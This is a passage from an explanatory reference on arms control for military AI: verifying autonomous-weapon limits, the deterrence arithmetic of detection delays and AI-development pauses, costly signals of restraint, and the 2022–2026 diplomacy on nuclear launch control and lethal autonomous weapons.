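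| Wreckage | A ban on certain sensors or processors | Who chose the target, and everything before the fighting starts |

Governments have concentrated on hardware because software spreads easily and is hard to monitor, according to the workshop proceedings *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Chips are a good indication of who can train the largest models, but they reveal little about drones, because drone software can run on a processor that uses less power than an incandescent light bulb.

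Exercises and radio signals are more useful for weapons, though both are ambiguous. If one operator launches 50 drones and they hit 50 separate targets within a minute, the operator can't have studied each target during the attack, with only 1.2 seconds for each. But someone may have approved all 50 beforehand. A drone that receives no signal in its last minutes may be choosing its own target or following a vehicle that its pilot selected before the signal failed.

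Wreckage can reveal what a weapon was able to do. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding an Nvidia processor in a Russian drone, the V2U, and said the drone could search for and select targets by itself. Establishing what a weapon did is much harder. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer said that the drone attacks only on an operator's command, and no one has shown publicly whether a Kargu-2 ever chose a target in Libya.

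All this evidence is better for exposing a breach than for confirming that a state is keeping its limit. But a state does not need proof to keep a conditional limit. In the two-state model, it should keep the limit if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Suppose it puts that chance at 40 percent, then sees the rival's drones repeatedly turn back when they lose contact. If that behavior is twice as likely when the rival is keeping the limit as when it is not, the estimate should rise to 57 percent, which is high enough for the state to keep its own limit. The evidence should count for less if the rival knows that others are watching and could easily stage it.

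### Inspecting part of a weapon, or the chips behind a model

*AI Verification*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes that inspectors examine a limited part of a system's software to confirm that any AI in the system cannot control certain functions, such as the use of force. In a drone, for example, the firing circuit might work only after it receives a coded signal from the operator's radio. Inspectors could check the circuit and the code connected to it without seeing the software that recognises targets.

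This would expose fewer secrets, but it would not stop a state from showing inspectors a compliant drone and sending different ones to the front. It would also make the drone useless under jamming, which is when armies most want autonomy. Lamberth and Scharre are more hopeful. They accept that any software-based military capability is hard to verify, but think states could still prohibit some uses of AI if they defined the ban clearly and used methods such as intrusive inspections.

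Daley considers monitoring the computing power used to train large models. In his example, the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above an agreed size. AI developers and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records of their chip use. A joint body would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. The aim would be to give each side warning of the other's progress without capping it.

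A large training run is easier to spot than a change in a drone's settings, because it needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. But the same data centre may serve businesses, spies and soldiers. Monitors could learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. Better AI would help them learn more from the records, including old ones. Daley expects a vicious circle in which a state that fears spying supplies less data, its rival becomes less certain and demands more, and the fear of spying grows.

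Daley also warns that engineers cannot decide how much certainty is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspections. Daley's main remedy is "filterability", separating the evidence of compliance from everything else and letting the inspected state check what the monitors collected. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile government.

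His proposal depends on both countries wanting warning more than secrecy, and a country that expected to gain a decisive lead would refuse. It would also do little to verify limits on weapons. A model far below any likely threshold can steer a drone, and an army can adapt a large model that a company trained openly for civilian customers. Beijing could learn from chip monitoring that a more capable American model was on its way, but not whether an officer or the model would choose the targets.

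### How late can a breach come to light?

A state can deter a breach without detecting it immediately. Suppose the two states play the prisoner's dilemma from the two-state model, with c = 0.5 and r = 1, in every period. Both begin by keeping the limit. If one secretly drops it, the other finds out after T periods, and both then abandon the limit permanently. Each state values a point in the next period at δ points now, where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.7, a point two periods away is worth 0.49 points now.

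A state that keeps the limit scores 0 in every period, while one that cheats scores 0.5 in each period until its rival finds out and −2.5 in every period after that. Keeping the limit is at least as good as cheating if the weighted losses after discovery are at least as large as the weighted gains before it.

The gains add up to 0.5(1 + δ + … + δ^(T−1)), which equals 0.5(1 − δ^T)/(1 − δ). The losses add up to 2.5δ^T/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives the condition for keeping the limit:

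2.5δ^T ≥ 0.5(1 − δ^T), or δ^T ≥ 1/6.

With δ = 0.7, δ^5 is about 0.168, just above one sixth, and δ^6 is about 0.118, so restraint holds with a delay of five periods but not six. More patient states, with δ = 0.9, could tolerate a delay of up to 17 periods, while states with δ = 0.5 could tolerate at most two.

The threat to drop the limit is believable, because a state that discovers a breach scores −2.5 by dropping its own limit and −5 by keeping it. But T runs until the state responds, which may be long after it discovers the breach. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, complains that the United States is usually reluctant to act on violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. For example, the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty in July 2014 but did not withdraw until August 2019.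 If a period is a year and δ is 0.7, those five years alone would use up the entire delay that deterrence allows.

If two states respond to any apparent breach by dropping their limits permanently, a software fault that looks like cheating will end limits that both meant to keep. They could agree to restore the limits after a while, but a milder punishment deters less, so they would have to detect breaches sooner.

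The calculation also assumes that the states are equal again once both have dropped the limit. A state that has secretly used autonomous drones for years may still have better data and more experienced crews. If this lead is worth a to it in each period after discovery, its later losses shrink from 2.5 to 2.5 − a, and the condition becomes δ^T ≥ 0.5/(3 − a).

| Value of the lasting lead (a) | δ^T must be at least | Longest delay with δ = 0.7 |
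|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/6 | 5 periods |
| 1 | 1/4 | 3 periods |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 period |
| 2.5 | 1 | None |

When the lead is worth 2.5, the cheat scores 0 after discovery, the same as if it had never cheated, so even a one-period delay is too long. The calculation no longer applies if the hidden breach lets the cheat win a war, because there may be no later periods in which to punish it.

How long a cheating army's lead would last depends on what it had gained. If the advantage is only a software setting, a rival can make the same change to its own drones within days, if it has kept a tested version ready. The rival can't acquire two years of combat data or thousands of trained crew members that quickly.

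### Agreements that run out of time

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines a case in which the time to respond to a breach keeps shrinking. Two countries, one six months ahead of the other, agree to pause development of the most advanced AI. Neither trains a better model during the pause, but both keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. The later one of them breaks the agreement, the more chips it starts with and the faster it advances.

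A country that is behind learns from the leader as well as from its own research. In Gan's scenario, 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's knowledge, and this source runs out as the gap closes, so a follower that cheats at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. If it starts cheating a year into the pause, it needs only 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. At that point the visible gap is still the same, but the leader has less than half as long to notice and respond.

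The deterrence calculation is similar to the one above. Each country scores 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that advances secretly scores 3.2 if nobody responds in time. Compared with a mutual pause, a secret advance therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails, so it is not worthwhile if the chance of detection in time is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. With the scores from the prisoner's dilemma above, the threshold is one in six.

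As the time the follower needs to catch up shrinks, monitors must find breaches faster, which costs more. Neither country will accept a monitoring cost above the 1.5 points it gains when both pause instead of racing. At the cost Gan assumes, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive once the follower can catch up in less than 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

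| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

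The last row matters for the United States and China if their computing power becomes more equal. A follower that is six months behind but has as many chips as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. But at half the assumed cost, even these two countries could begin an agreement.

Gan says that the dates follow from chosen inputs and do not predict how long a treaty would last. Monitors in the model never raise a false alarm. The model also counts being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat, although the leader in the same scenario still reaches the final level of capability first. Even if a 32 percent chance of detection were enough to deter a calculating rival, few defence ministers would find it reassuring, because 68 percent of secret advances would succeed.

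The results also depend on how dangerous governments think a race would be. If both believed the scenario's own estimate of an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to respond would not be believable. Safety research during the pause would gradually make a race less dangerous and the threat more believable. With that estimate, the agreement could hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

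Stockpiles could have a similar effect on a limit on weapons, although Gan's dates don't cover drones. An army that requires approval for each strike can keep buying drones that would work without it. Dropping the rule would give the army a small advantage overnight if it had 1,000 such drones, and possibly a decisive one if it had a million, even though it had kept its limit until then. Hegseth's plan to go from thousands of systems to millions would therefore make it harder for China to rely on any American promise about approval, even if no one in the Pentagon intended to break it.

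### Showing restraint without inspectors

A state can also try to reassure its rivals by doing things that would be pointless or against its interests if it meant to break its word. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explores how the United States could do this if it had AI that outperforms people at most or all mental work. Rivals might fear that such AI would let the United States threaten their survival, and might attack before it could. The United States would need to convince them that it would not use the AI this way.

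"Decoding Intentions" distinguishes four kinds of costly signal. A government ties its hands when it makes a public promise that it can't break without damaging its reputation. It pays a sunk cost when it spends something now that it can't recover, and an instalment cost when it commits itself to future spending, such as the upkeep of a base abroad. A reducible cost works like a deposit, which the government gets back if it keeps its promise.

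In their analysis, sunk and instalment costs do little to distinguish a peaceful state from an aggressive one. An aggressive state that plans to crush its rivals gains even more from avoiding an early attack than a peaceful state does, so it will accept any such cost that the peaceful state would. A promise can work, but only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as what the aggressive state hopes to gain. With very powerful AI, that gain might be larger than any penalty. Leaders may also change, or become more ambitious as their power grows.

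A stronger method would make it impossible for a country to do what its rivals fear. The United States might build weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks, or that shut down when they cross a certain border. It might keep some of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host country could seize them if the United States broke its word. Patell and Guest call these ideas speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today. Rivals would also have to verify that a weapon had such a lock and that no unlocked version existed, which raises the problem of inspection again.

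Other measures are closer to ordinary politics. Congress could demand a say before any first strike and more information about secret weapons programmes, and the Pentagon could update Directive 3000.09. Patell and Guest warn that a new directive might alarm rivals rather than reassure them, if they took it as a sign that the United States had discovered something. They argue that restraint deserves comparison with other strategies, but do not claim it is the best. Restraint would be easier, they argue, if rivals were unsure whether American AI would give such an advantage.

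Present weapons offer much smaller gains than AI of that kind, so some signals are more useful. Suppose that in the two-state model a rival will keep its limit only if it first sees a state give something up, such as by retiring a useful drone. A state in the prisoner's dilemma would cheat afterwards, and the rival's trust would raise the cheating state's score from −2.5 to 0.5, a gain of 3. A state for which the limit is conditional would keep it, and mutual restraint would raise that state's score from −5 to 0, a gain of 5. A sacrifice of 4 points is then worthwhile for the honest state but not for the cheat. If the advantage from being the only one without the limit doubled, from g = 2 to g = 4, the cheat would also gain 5, and the rival could not use any sacrifice to tell them apart. Patell and Guest fear this situation with very powerful AI.

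Reputation also matters more with present weapons, because a country that fields autonomous drones still needs allies and trading partners afterwards. Simple physical locks can also be applied to these weapons. To obey a geographical limit, a drone only has to determine its location, whereas a weapon that may fire only in self-defence has to determine whether an attack has begun. An enemy could still give the drone a false location by faking satellite navigation signals.

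Chinese leaders face less scrutiny at home than an American president does, so they have fewer ways to bind themselves with a public promise. Dodge and Hochberg would see this as another reason for the United States not to bind itself. Patell and Guest answer a similar objection by saying that restraint is meant to protect the United States from a war, not to help its rivals.

Changes of leadership are as much of a problem for limits on present weapons as for limits on future ones. A Chinese planner who fully believed the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 would have had to reconsider when President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite it.

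## What do shared rules without inspection add?

A president who rewrites a national directive has to justify the change only at home. If other governments have publicly adopted the same rule, the president also has to justify the change to them, even without inspections. A shared rule can also give states a common definition of what they have ruled out, and regular meetings where they can accuse each other of breaking it.

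In the two-state model, let k be the harm to a state's reputation if it drops a limit it has promised others it will keep. Keeping the limit is then better if g < c + r + k when the rival keeps its own, and if l < c + r + k when the rival does not. For the conditional limit, c + r is 3 and l is 4, so a k above 1 makes the limit worth keeping even if the rival does not keep its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, c + r is 1.5, so k must exceed 0.5 to make the limit worth keeping when the rival keeps its own, and 2.5 when the rival does not.

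A smaller k also helps with a conditional limit, because the state can be less confident that its rival will keep the limit and still keep it itself. With k = 0.5, the state should keep the limit if it sees more than a 25 percent chance that the rival will too, instead of 50 percent. If nobody blames a state for following a rival's breach, the threshold is 40 percent.

Without inspectors, though, many breaches go unnoticed. If outsiders notice only one in five, a state that commits a breach expects to lose a fifth of k, so k must be above 5 for the conditional limit to be worth keeping alone. Vague wording has a similar effect, since a state accused of a breach can argue that it committed none.

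### Human control of nuclear launch

In the summer of 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. They described this as their long-standing policy, so by their own account they gave up nothing. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, urged China and Russia to make the same commitment.

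China did so in part on 16 November 2024, when President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments had never said this together before. But their statement does not cover the actions that inform the decision, such as using software to detect incoming missiles. The three Western governments promised to keep people involved in those actions too. Under the Lima statement, a leader could still order a launch within minutes of a computer's false alarm.

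Russia has made no comparable pledge. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for sending launch orders to its missiles if an attack had killed the leadership. Former Soviet officers have said a small crew in a bunker must take the last step. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still in service. If the officers are right, Russia could probably accept the Lima wording without changing Perimeter, because people would still release the missiles.

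No public evidence shows that any of the four states that made these promises has let AI launch a nuclear weapon, or that any of them had planned to. A country whose submarines can survive a first strike has reason to keep a ban on automated launch even if no other country does, so restraint since 2022 is weak evidence that the promises worked. The promises may still have calmed fears. An American planner who suspects that China has automated its launch orders has a reason to shorten American launch procedures, and Xi's public statement makes the planner somewhat less likely to win that argument in Washington. The Senate's draft defence bill would ban AI launch decisions and bind American officials more tightly than anything Biden said in Lima.

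### A national policy that 58 states endorsed

In February 2023 the State Department published its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. CNAS's *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (2023) explains that the declaration built on Pentagon documents, including Directive 3000.09, and proposes that the United States and its allies turn it into a joint commitment.

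States that endorse the declaration agree to review AI systems for compliance with international law, make them auditable, reduce unintended bias, test them, and train the people who use them. Senior officials should oversee the uses with the gravest consequences, and operators should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly all of these measures are safeguards. The first version repeated the promise about nuclear weapons, but the State Department removed it from the revised text it opened for endorsement in November 2023.

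By 27 November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, many of them American allies, but China, Russia and India had not. It therefore does not apply to the states that American planners worry about most, although it may serve as a template for smaller armed forces that have no policy of their own.

CNAS considered the broad wording a strength because many countries could easily agree to it. The wording also makes a breach hard to prove, because each government decides for itself how much testing is enough and which uses are serious enough to need senior oversight. American practice shows how loose the promise is, since four of the ten Pentagon projects in the GAO survey had no requirements matching the department's own, similar tenets, and no other endorser is known to have complained.

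CNAS also warned that without significant American effort the declaration "could easily die on the vine". Under Biden, the endorsing states held a first plenary meeting in Maryland in March 2024 and set up working groups. The Trump administration has not publicly withdrawn from the declaration, but it does not appear to have recruited any new states. In August 2026 the State Department's page on the declaration was still dated November 2024.

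### The summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits, known as REAIM, in 2023. Each summit produced a non-binding text that governments could endorse.

| Summit | States that endorsed the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Nearly 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 of 96 attending | Yes | No |
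| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

The share of attending states that endorsed the text fell from about 62 percent in Seoul to 41 percent in A Coruña. The 2026 text was more concrete than the earlier ones, which may have put some governments off even though it was not binding. Strained relations between the United States and its European allies also made some delegations hesitate. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves while their adversaries moved ahead.

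China and the United States both signed in 2023, when the text required little, and neither signed the new text three years later. Refusing to sign did not violate the 2023 text, but any concern either government had about its reputation was too weak to make it sign.

### The definition that experts agreed on

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. They add a protocol for each kind of weapon they want to restrict, and it binds only the states that join it. The parties have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. In 2023 they gave a group of government experts three years to write "a set of elements of an instrument", according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). The group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

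*Rolling text* (2025), the GGE on LAWS's December draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by an operator. The final report excludes cases in which the people planning an attack choose the specific target and the time, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). The Army's imagined munition, which circles until it finds any tank of one model, would count, but a drone that follows a vehicle its pilot has just selected probably would not. Directive 3000.09 draws the line in a similar place, which would make it easier for other states to ask the Pentagon whether a particular weapon crosses it.

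The report tells states to keep these weapons under responsible human command, restrict their targets, duration and area, and, where feasible, make it possible to deactivate them. It also says nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. The Army could meet all these requirements with a map, a time limit and an abort button. The International Committee of the Red Cross complained that the experts had restated general principles of the law of war without agreeing on any prohibition. The experts left out a widely supported ban on weapons whose behaviour people cannot predict, and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

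### The conference of November 2026

On 29 October the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the convention's parties to negotiate an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. *UN to debate rules for 'killer robots'*, an Agence France-Presse report in The Times of Israel, lists China, Iran and Saudi Arabia among those that abstained. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations described China's position as "carefully cultivated ambiguity". Abstaining is consistent with China's earlier proposal to ban only weapons with five unlikely characteristics, because negotiations might have produced a broader ban.

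The General Assembly can pass a resolution by majority, but the convention's parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision at their review conference. The conference, held every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November with several proposals to consider.

| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
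| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| A draft mandate in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument whose legal force is undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The United States, Russia and Israel mainly argued that the existing law of war is sufficient, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*. An American working paper of 4 November added that governments could revise a non-binding text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomy, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal restrictions.

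The point about revision is sound, because a treaty that defined AI in 2026 might look outdated by 2030. The point about speed is hard to reconcile with the American timetable, under which states would wait three years for a first version. Autonomy may well spare civilians in some attacks, for example if a drone can break off when its camera detects a child. A treaty could allow that use and still ban weapons that search for people to attack.

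Smaller states have another reason for caution. Japan's government wrote in 2024 that it wanted effective rules rather than legally binding provisions, and that the states with advanced technology had to take part. In this reference's terms, Japan treats the limit as conditional. North Korea and Russia voted against October's resolution and China abstained, so a protocol might bind Japan while leaving its neighbours' weapons unrestricted. Semblen's *UN Geneva talks on autonomous weapons rules* (2026) relays Politico reporting in which two EU diplomats named Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey among the other states resisting binding rules.

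Supporters replied that existing law does not address these weapons' particular risks. The law forbids attacks on wounded or surrendering soldiers, for example, but WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, doubted that current technology can recognize the signs that a soldier is wounded or surrendering. Human rights groups feared that cheap autonomous weapons would reach terrorists and repressive police forces. The seven states with the fastest timetable argued that negotiators could settle the remaining disagreements and that another round of discussion would only repeat them.

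The number of states that agreed with them depends on the question. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 that support a binding instrument, more than the convention has members, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) lists those ready to negotiate from the experts' text. Khaama Press relayed a Reuters count of around 100 states that wanted binding rules fairly soon. If all of those were parties to the convention, they made up 78 percent of its members. The 163 votes in October are weaker evidence of support for a treaty, because the resolution called for negotiations on an instrument without requiring it to be binding.

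Procedural disputes took up much of the week. On the first day, Russia blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session, and no other state backed it, according to a German Press Agency report relayed in IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, so they could not formally review how states were applying the convention. Without such a review, governments lose a natural occasion to complain about each other. The 2025 annual meeting had been no better for that purpose, since it skipped the general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

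The parties reached agreement early on 21 November, after the scheduled end. The text they adopted gives the experts two years to write an instrument, by consensus, that explains how the law of war applies to these weapons and how states should carry it out. The experts must also consider whether that law needs further development and recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. They will first meet on 1 March 2027 and will report to the parties in 2028.

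The parties settled on the word "elaborate" for the text, which does not contain "negotiate". Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, said some delegations had objected to "negotiate", Yeni Şafak reported in *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The result resembles a proposal from Britain, Germany and France, who wanted negotiations that left open whether the outcome would be legally binding.

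The decision is a modest advance on the 2023 mandate, because the experts must now write an instrument and not just its elements. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", the Turkish outlet Anews reported. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, was less pleased, saying that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The experts' recommendation in 2028 also needs consensus, so the states that resisted a protocol this year can block one then. Anews noted that Stop Killer Robots had already named the General Assembly as a possible alternative, since no single state can veto negotiations there, though the states that most want autonomous weapons would be free to stay away.

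### The American and Chinese channel

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, six months before the Lima statement. After Trump and Xi held a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November.

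The United States and China announced talks and a communication channel, but no limit on any weapon. The channel could still prevent an accident from ending a limit that both sides meant to keep. If an American drone attacked a Chinese ship because its software had failed, the Pentagon could say so within the hour, before Chinese commanders concluded that the United States had dropped its rules. But Chinese officials would have to answer, and in February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Even if they answered, an American official could offer little proof that the software had failed.

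### Did any state act differently?

One of the convention's protocols probably changed what a state built, even though it has no inspection system. In 1995, as the parties were finishing this protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently, the Pentagon adopted a similar policy and cancelled the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted laser that was close to production. The protocol had 111 parties by May 2026, but the United States did not join until 2009, so it gave up the weapon long before the treaty bound it. The laser was easier to give up because it had a narrow purpose that soldiers could achieve in other ways.

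The landmine ban shows that a shared rule can influence even a state that rejects it, though perhaps not permanently. The United States never joined the Ottawa Convention, but it gradually stopped deploying anti-personnel mines and reduced its stocks, as WGCU points out. In November 2024, Biden agreed to send such mines to Ukraine, which had joined the treaty. Both governments had decided that the mines' value against a Russian advance outweighed the criticism.

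Military AI has no comparable case. No government is known to have cancelled or redesigned a weapon because of the nuclear statements, the Political Declaration, the summits or the Geneva talks. The clearest change, China's affirmation in Lima, was a change in what China said. The experts' definition may prove more useful than any of the promises, because a government can now ask a rival whether a weapon fits the definition and compare the answer with what the weapon does.

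Diplomats act as if the wording matters. American and Russian negotiators reportedly cut safeguards from the experts' text in September, although it bound nobody, and delegations argued in November over a single verb. They would have had little reason to do this if they expected to ignore the result without consequence. They may have feared that a non-binding text would later become a treaty, or that allies and courts would cite it against them. Either way, k is probably above zero, though the record contains no evidence that it is large enough to make an army give up a weapon it badly wants.

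A breach would also be hard to establish. Reports conflict on whether fully autonomous weapons are already in use. Agence France-Presse wrote that Russia had reportedly used them to deadly effect in Ukraine, while experts told the German Press Agency that there was no evidence of such use yet. Semblen's roundup includes a strike by an AI-guided Russian drone on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia that killed three civilians, though reports differ on the month. If other governments raised that strike in Geneva, Russia could answer that a pilot had chosen the target, and those governments would have no agreed way to check.

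## How can a limit be written to survive competition?

The wording of a limit can decide whether it holds in a war. In 1899 European powers agreed not to use projectiles that spread poison gas. At Ypres in 1915 German troops released chlorine from canisters instead, which the text technically allowed, as Lamberth and Scharre recount.

### What makes a limit workable

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, the longer study behind that article, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) separate the reasons states want arms control from the conditions that let it work. States weigh a weapon's military value against its "horribleness", which covers cruel injuries, harm to civilians and the risk of instability. Whether a limit then works depends on how clear it is, whether armies can obey it, whether rivals can check compliance, and how many states must take part.

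Military value usually matters most, but not always. Gas is useful even when it kills nobody, because it forces enemy soldiers into masks that restrict their breathing, vision and aim, yet most armies have given it up.

The framework concerns agreements between states, and only part of it applies to a state acting alone.

| Factor | Difficulty with AI | Does it matter to a state acting alone? |
|---|---|---|
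| Military value | Officers may overrate a "game-changing" technology | Yes, because it determines the cost of restraint |
| Horribleness | Nobody may know the harm until armies use the weapon | Yes |
| Clarity | "No AI" could cover almost any software | Yes, because its own troops must apply the rule |
| Ability to comply | Software may break the rule by accident | Yes |
| Verification | Outsiders can't see what software does | Only if the limit is conditional |
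| Number of states needed | Many states can obtain AI | Only if the limit is conditional |

Scharre and Lamberth also find that an agreement's legal status has had little effect on whether states kept it, since states have broken treaties and honoured informal understandings. This finding covers only agreements between states. Within a state, a statute can still stop a defence minister from unilaterally abandoning a limit.

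### Research or deployment?

A country can forbid developing a weapon, fielding it, or using it in certain ways. The case for acting early is that nobody depends on the weapon yet. Once it is in service, commanders' plans rely on it and officials' careers are tied to it.

Early rules also rest on guesses. The governments that met in 1899 banned expanding bullets, which many police forces now use because they are less likely to pass through one person and hit another. A ban on military AI research would face a further difficulty, since the same research helps drones recognise people and cars brake for them. The ban would also leave the state less able to defend itself against AI weapons.

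A state acting alone usually does better to allow research and forbid fielding. If a rival fields the weapon, a state with a tested design may need months rather than years to respond. But a rival will find the promise less reassuring, as Soviet officials did when Nixon kept biological research for defence. The state can reduce that suspicion by not keeping a large stock of finished weapons.

### A simple line or a graded one?

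Armies in the Second World War largely refrained from using gas against enemies who could reply in kind, even though they couldn't negotiate rules. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a rule allowing some gas would have left each side guessing how much the other would accept, where and against whom, whereas a rule of no gas avoided those questions. He used the term "focal point" for a solution that people settle on without talking because it stands out. He mentioned other possible rules, such as allowing gas only against soldiers or only for defending forces. Some might have been more sensible, but an enemy was less likely to arrive at the same one independently.

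History fits his reasoning. According to Scharre and Lamberth, total bans have generally held better in war than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. At the start of the First World War, a submarine was supposed to surface, warn a merchant ship and take its crew aboard before sinking it. Germany tried to comply at first, but even a lightly armed merchant ship could threaten a submarine on the surface.

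However, submarines and bombers were also far more valuable than gas, so states may have broken the graded rules simply because they badly wanted the weapons. Complicated rules can work. American and Soviet missile treaties ran to many pages and held for years, though they involved only two main parties and applied in peacetime.

A ban on all autonomy in weapons would be clear, but it would also prohibit ships' automated missile defences. One alternative is to define the weapon by its purpose, as the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers does. The protocol bans lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently and sets no limit on power, so better lasers have not made it obsolete. Purpose is harder to define in software, because engineers can retrain a drone that looks for trucks to look for people.

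Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, whatever their software. Outsiders could check such a ban much more easily than one that depends on software. But an army fighting a war like Ukraine's would have to give up the piloted drones it relies on every day, and its government is unlikely to agree to that. The best limit is therefore the simplest one that still allows the uses the state is unwilling to give up.

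### Permanent, or until a rival breaks out?

In 1607 Japan's Tokugawa government began bringing gunmaking under its control. It paid gunsmiths whether they worked or not and ordered very few guns. Japan had just emerged from a long civil war, and the government had no serious rival at home. The restraint lasted about 250 years. The American warships that arrived in 1853 carried 64-pound guns, while Japan's coastal cannons were more than 200 years old and fired shot of six to eight pounds.

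A permanent limit suits a use that a state would reject whatever its rivals did, such as automated nuclear launch. A conditional limit needs some way to end if a rival deploys what the limit forbids, and a release clause specifies in advance how that would happen.

In March 1936 Britain, France and the United States signed the London Naval Treaty, which capped battleships at 35,000 tons and their guns at 14 inches. Under the text reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, the gun limit would rise automatically to 16 inches unless the other parties to the 1922 Washington treaty, among them Japan, accepted 14 inches by April 1937. A separate "escalator clause" let a signatory exceed the treaty's limits if a country outside the treaty authorised, built or bought a ship above them, but only as far as the signatory's security required. The signatory first had to tell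 the others what it planned and why, consult them on keeping the change small, and wait three months.

Japan had walked out of the conference and did not accept the 14-inch limit on guns. The United States switched its *North Carolina* class to 16-inch guns, although its designers had armoured the ships against 14-inch shells. Britain kept 14-inch guns on its *King George V* class. In early 1938, Britain, France and the United States asked Japan whether it was building larger ships, and Japan refused to say. The three governments then agreed on a new limit of 45,000 tons, according to *Second London Naval Treaty*. Japan had already begun building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

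Although the clause did nothing to restrain Japan, it let the signatories respond together and settle on a new ceiling without knowing exactly what Japan was building. Navy General Board, a naval history site, notes that solid evidence for an accusation was unavailable and describes the clause as a hedge. Its main weakness was that a navy can't redesign a battleship in three months. The Second World War ended the arrangement in 1939, three years before the treaty was due to expire.

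Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) deals with catastrophic risks from the company's models and is separate from the military restrictions Anthropic defended in court. Earlier versions required Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February, ties any required pause to what competitors are doing.

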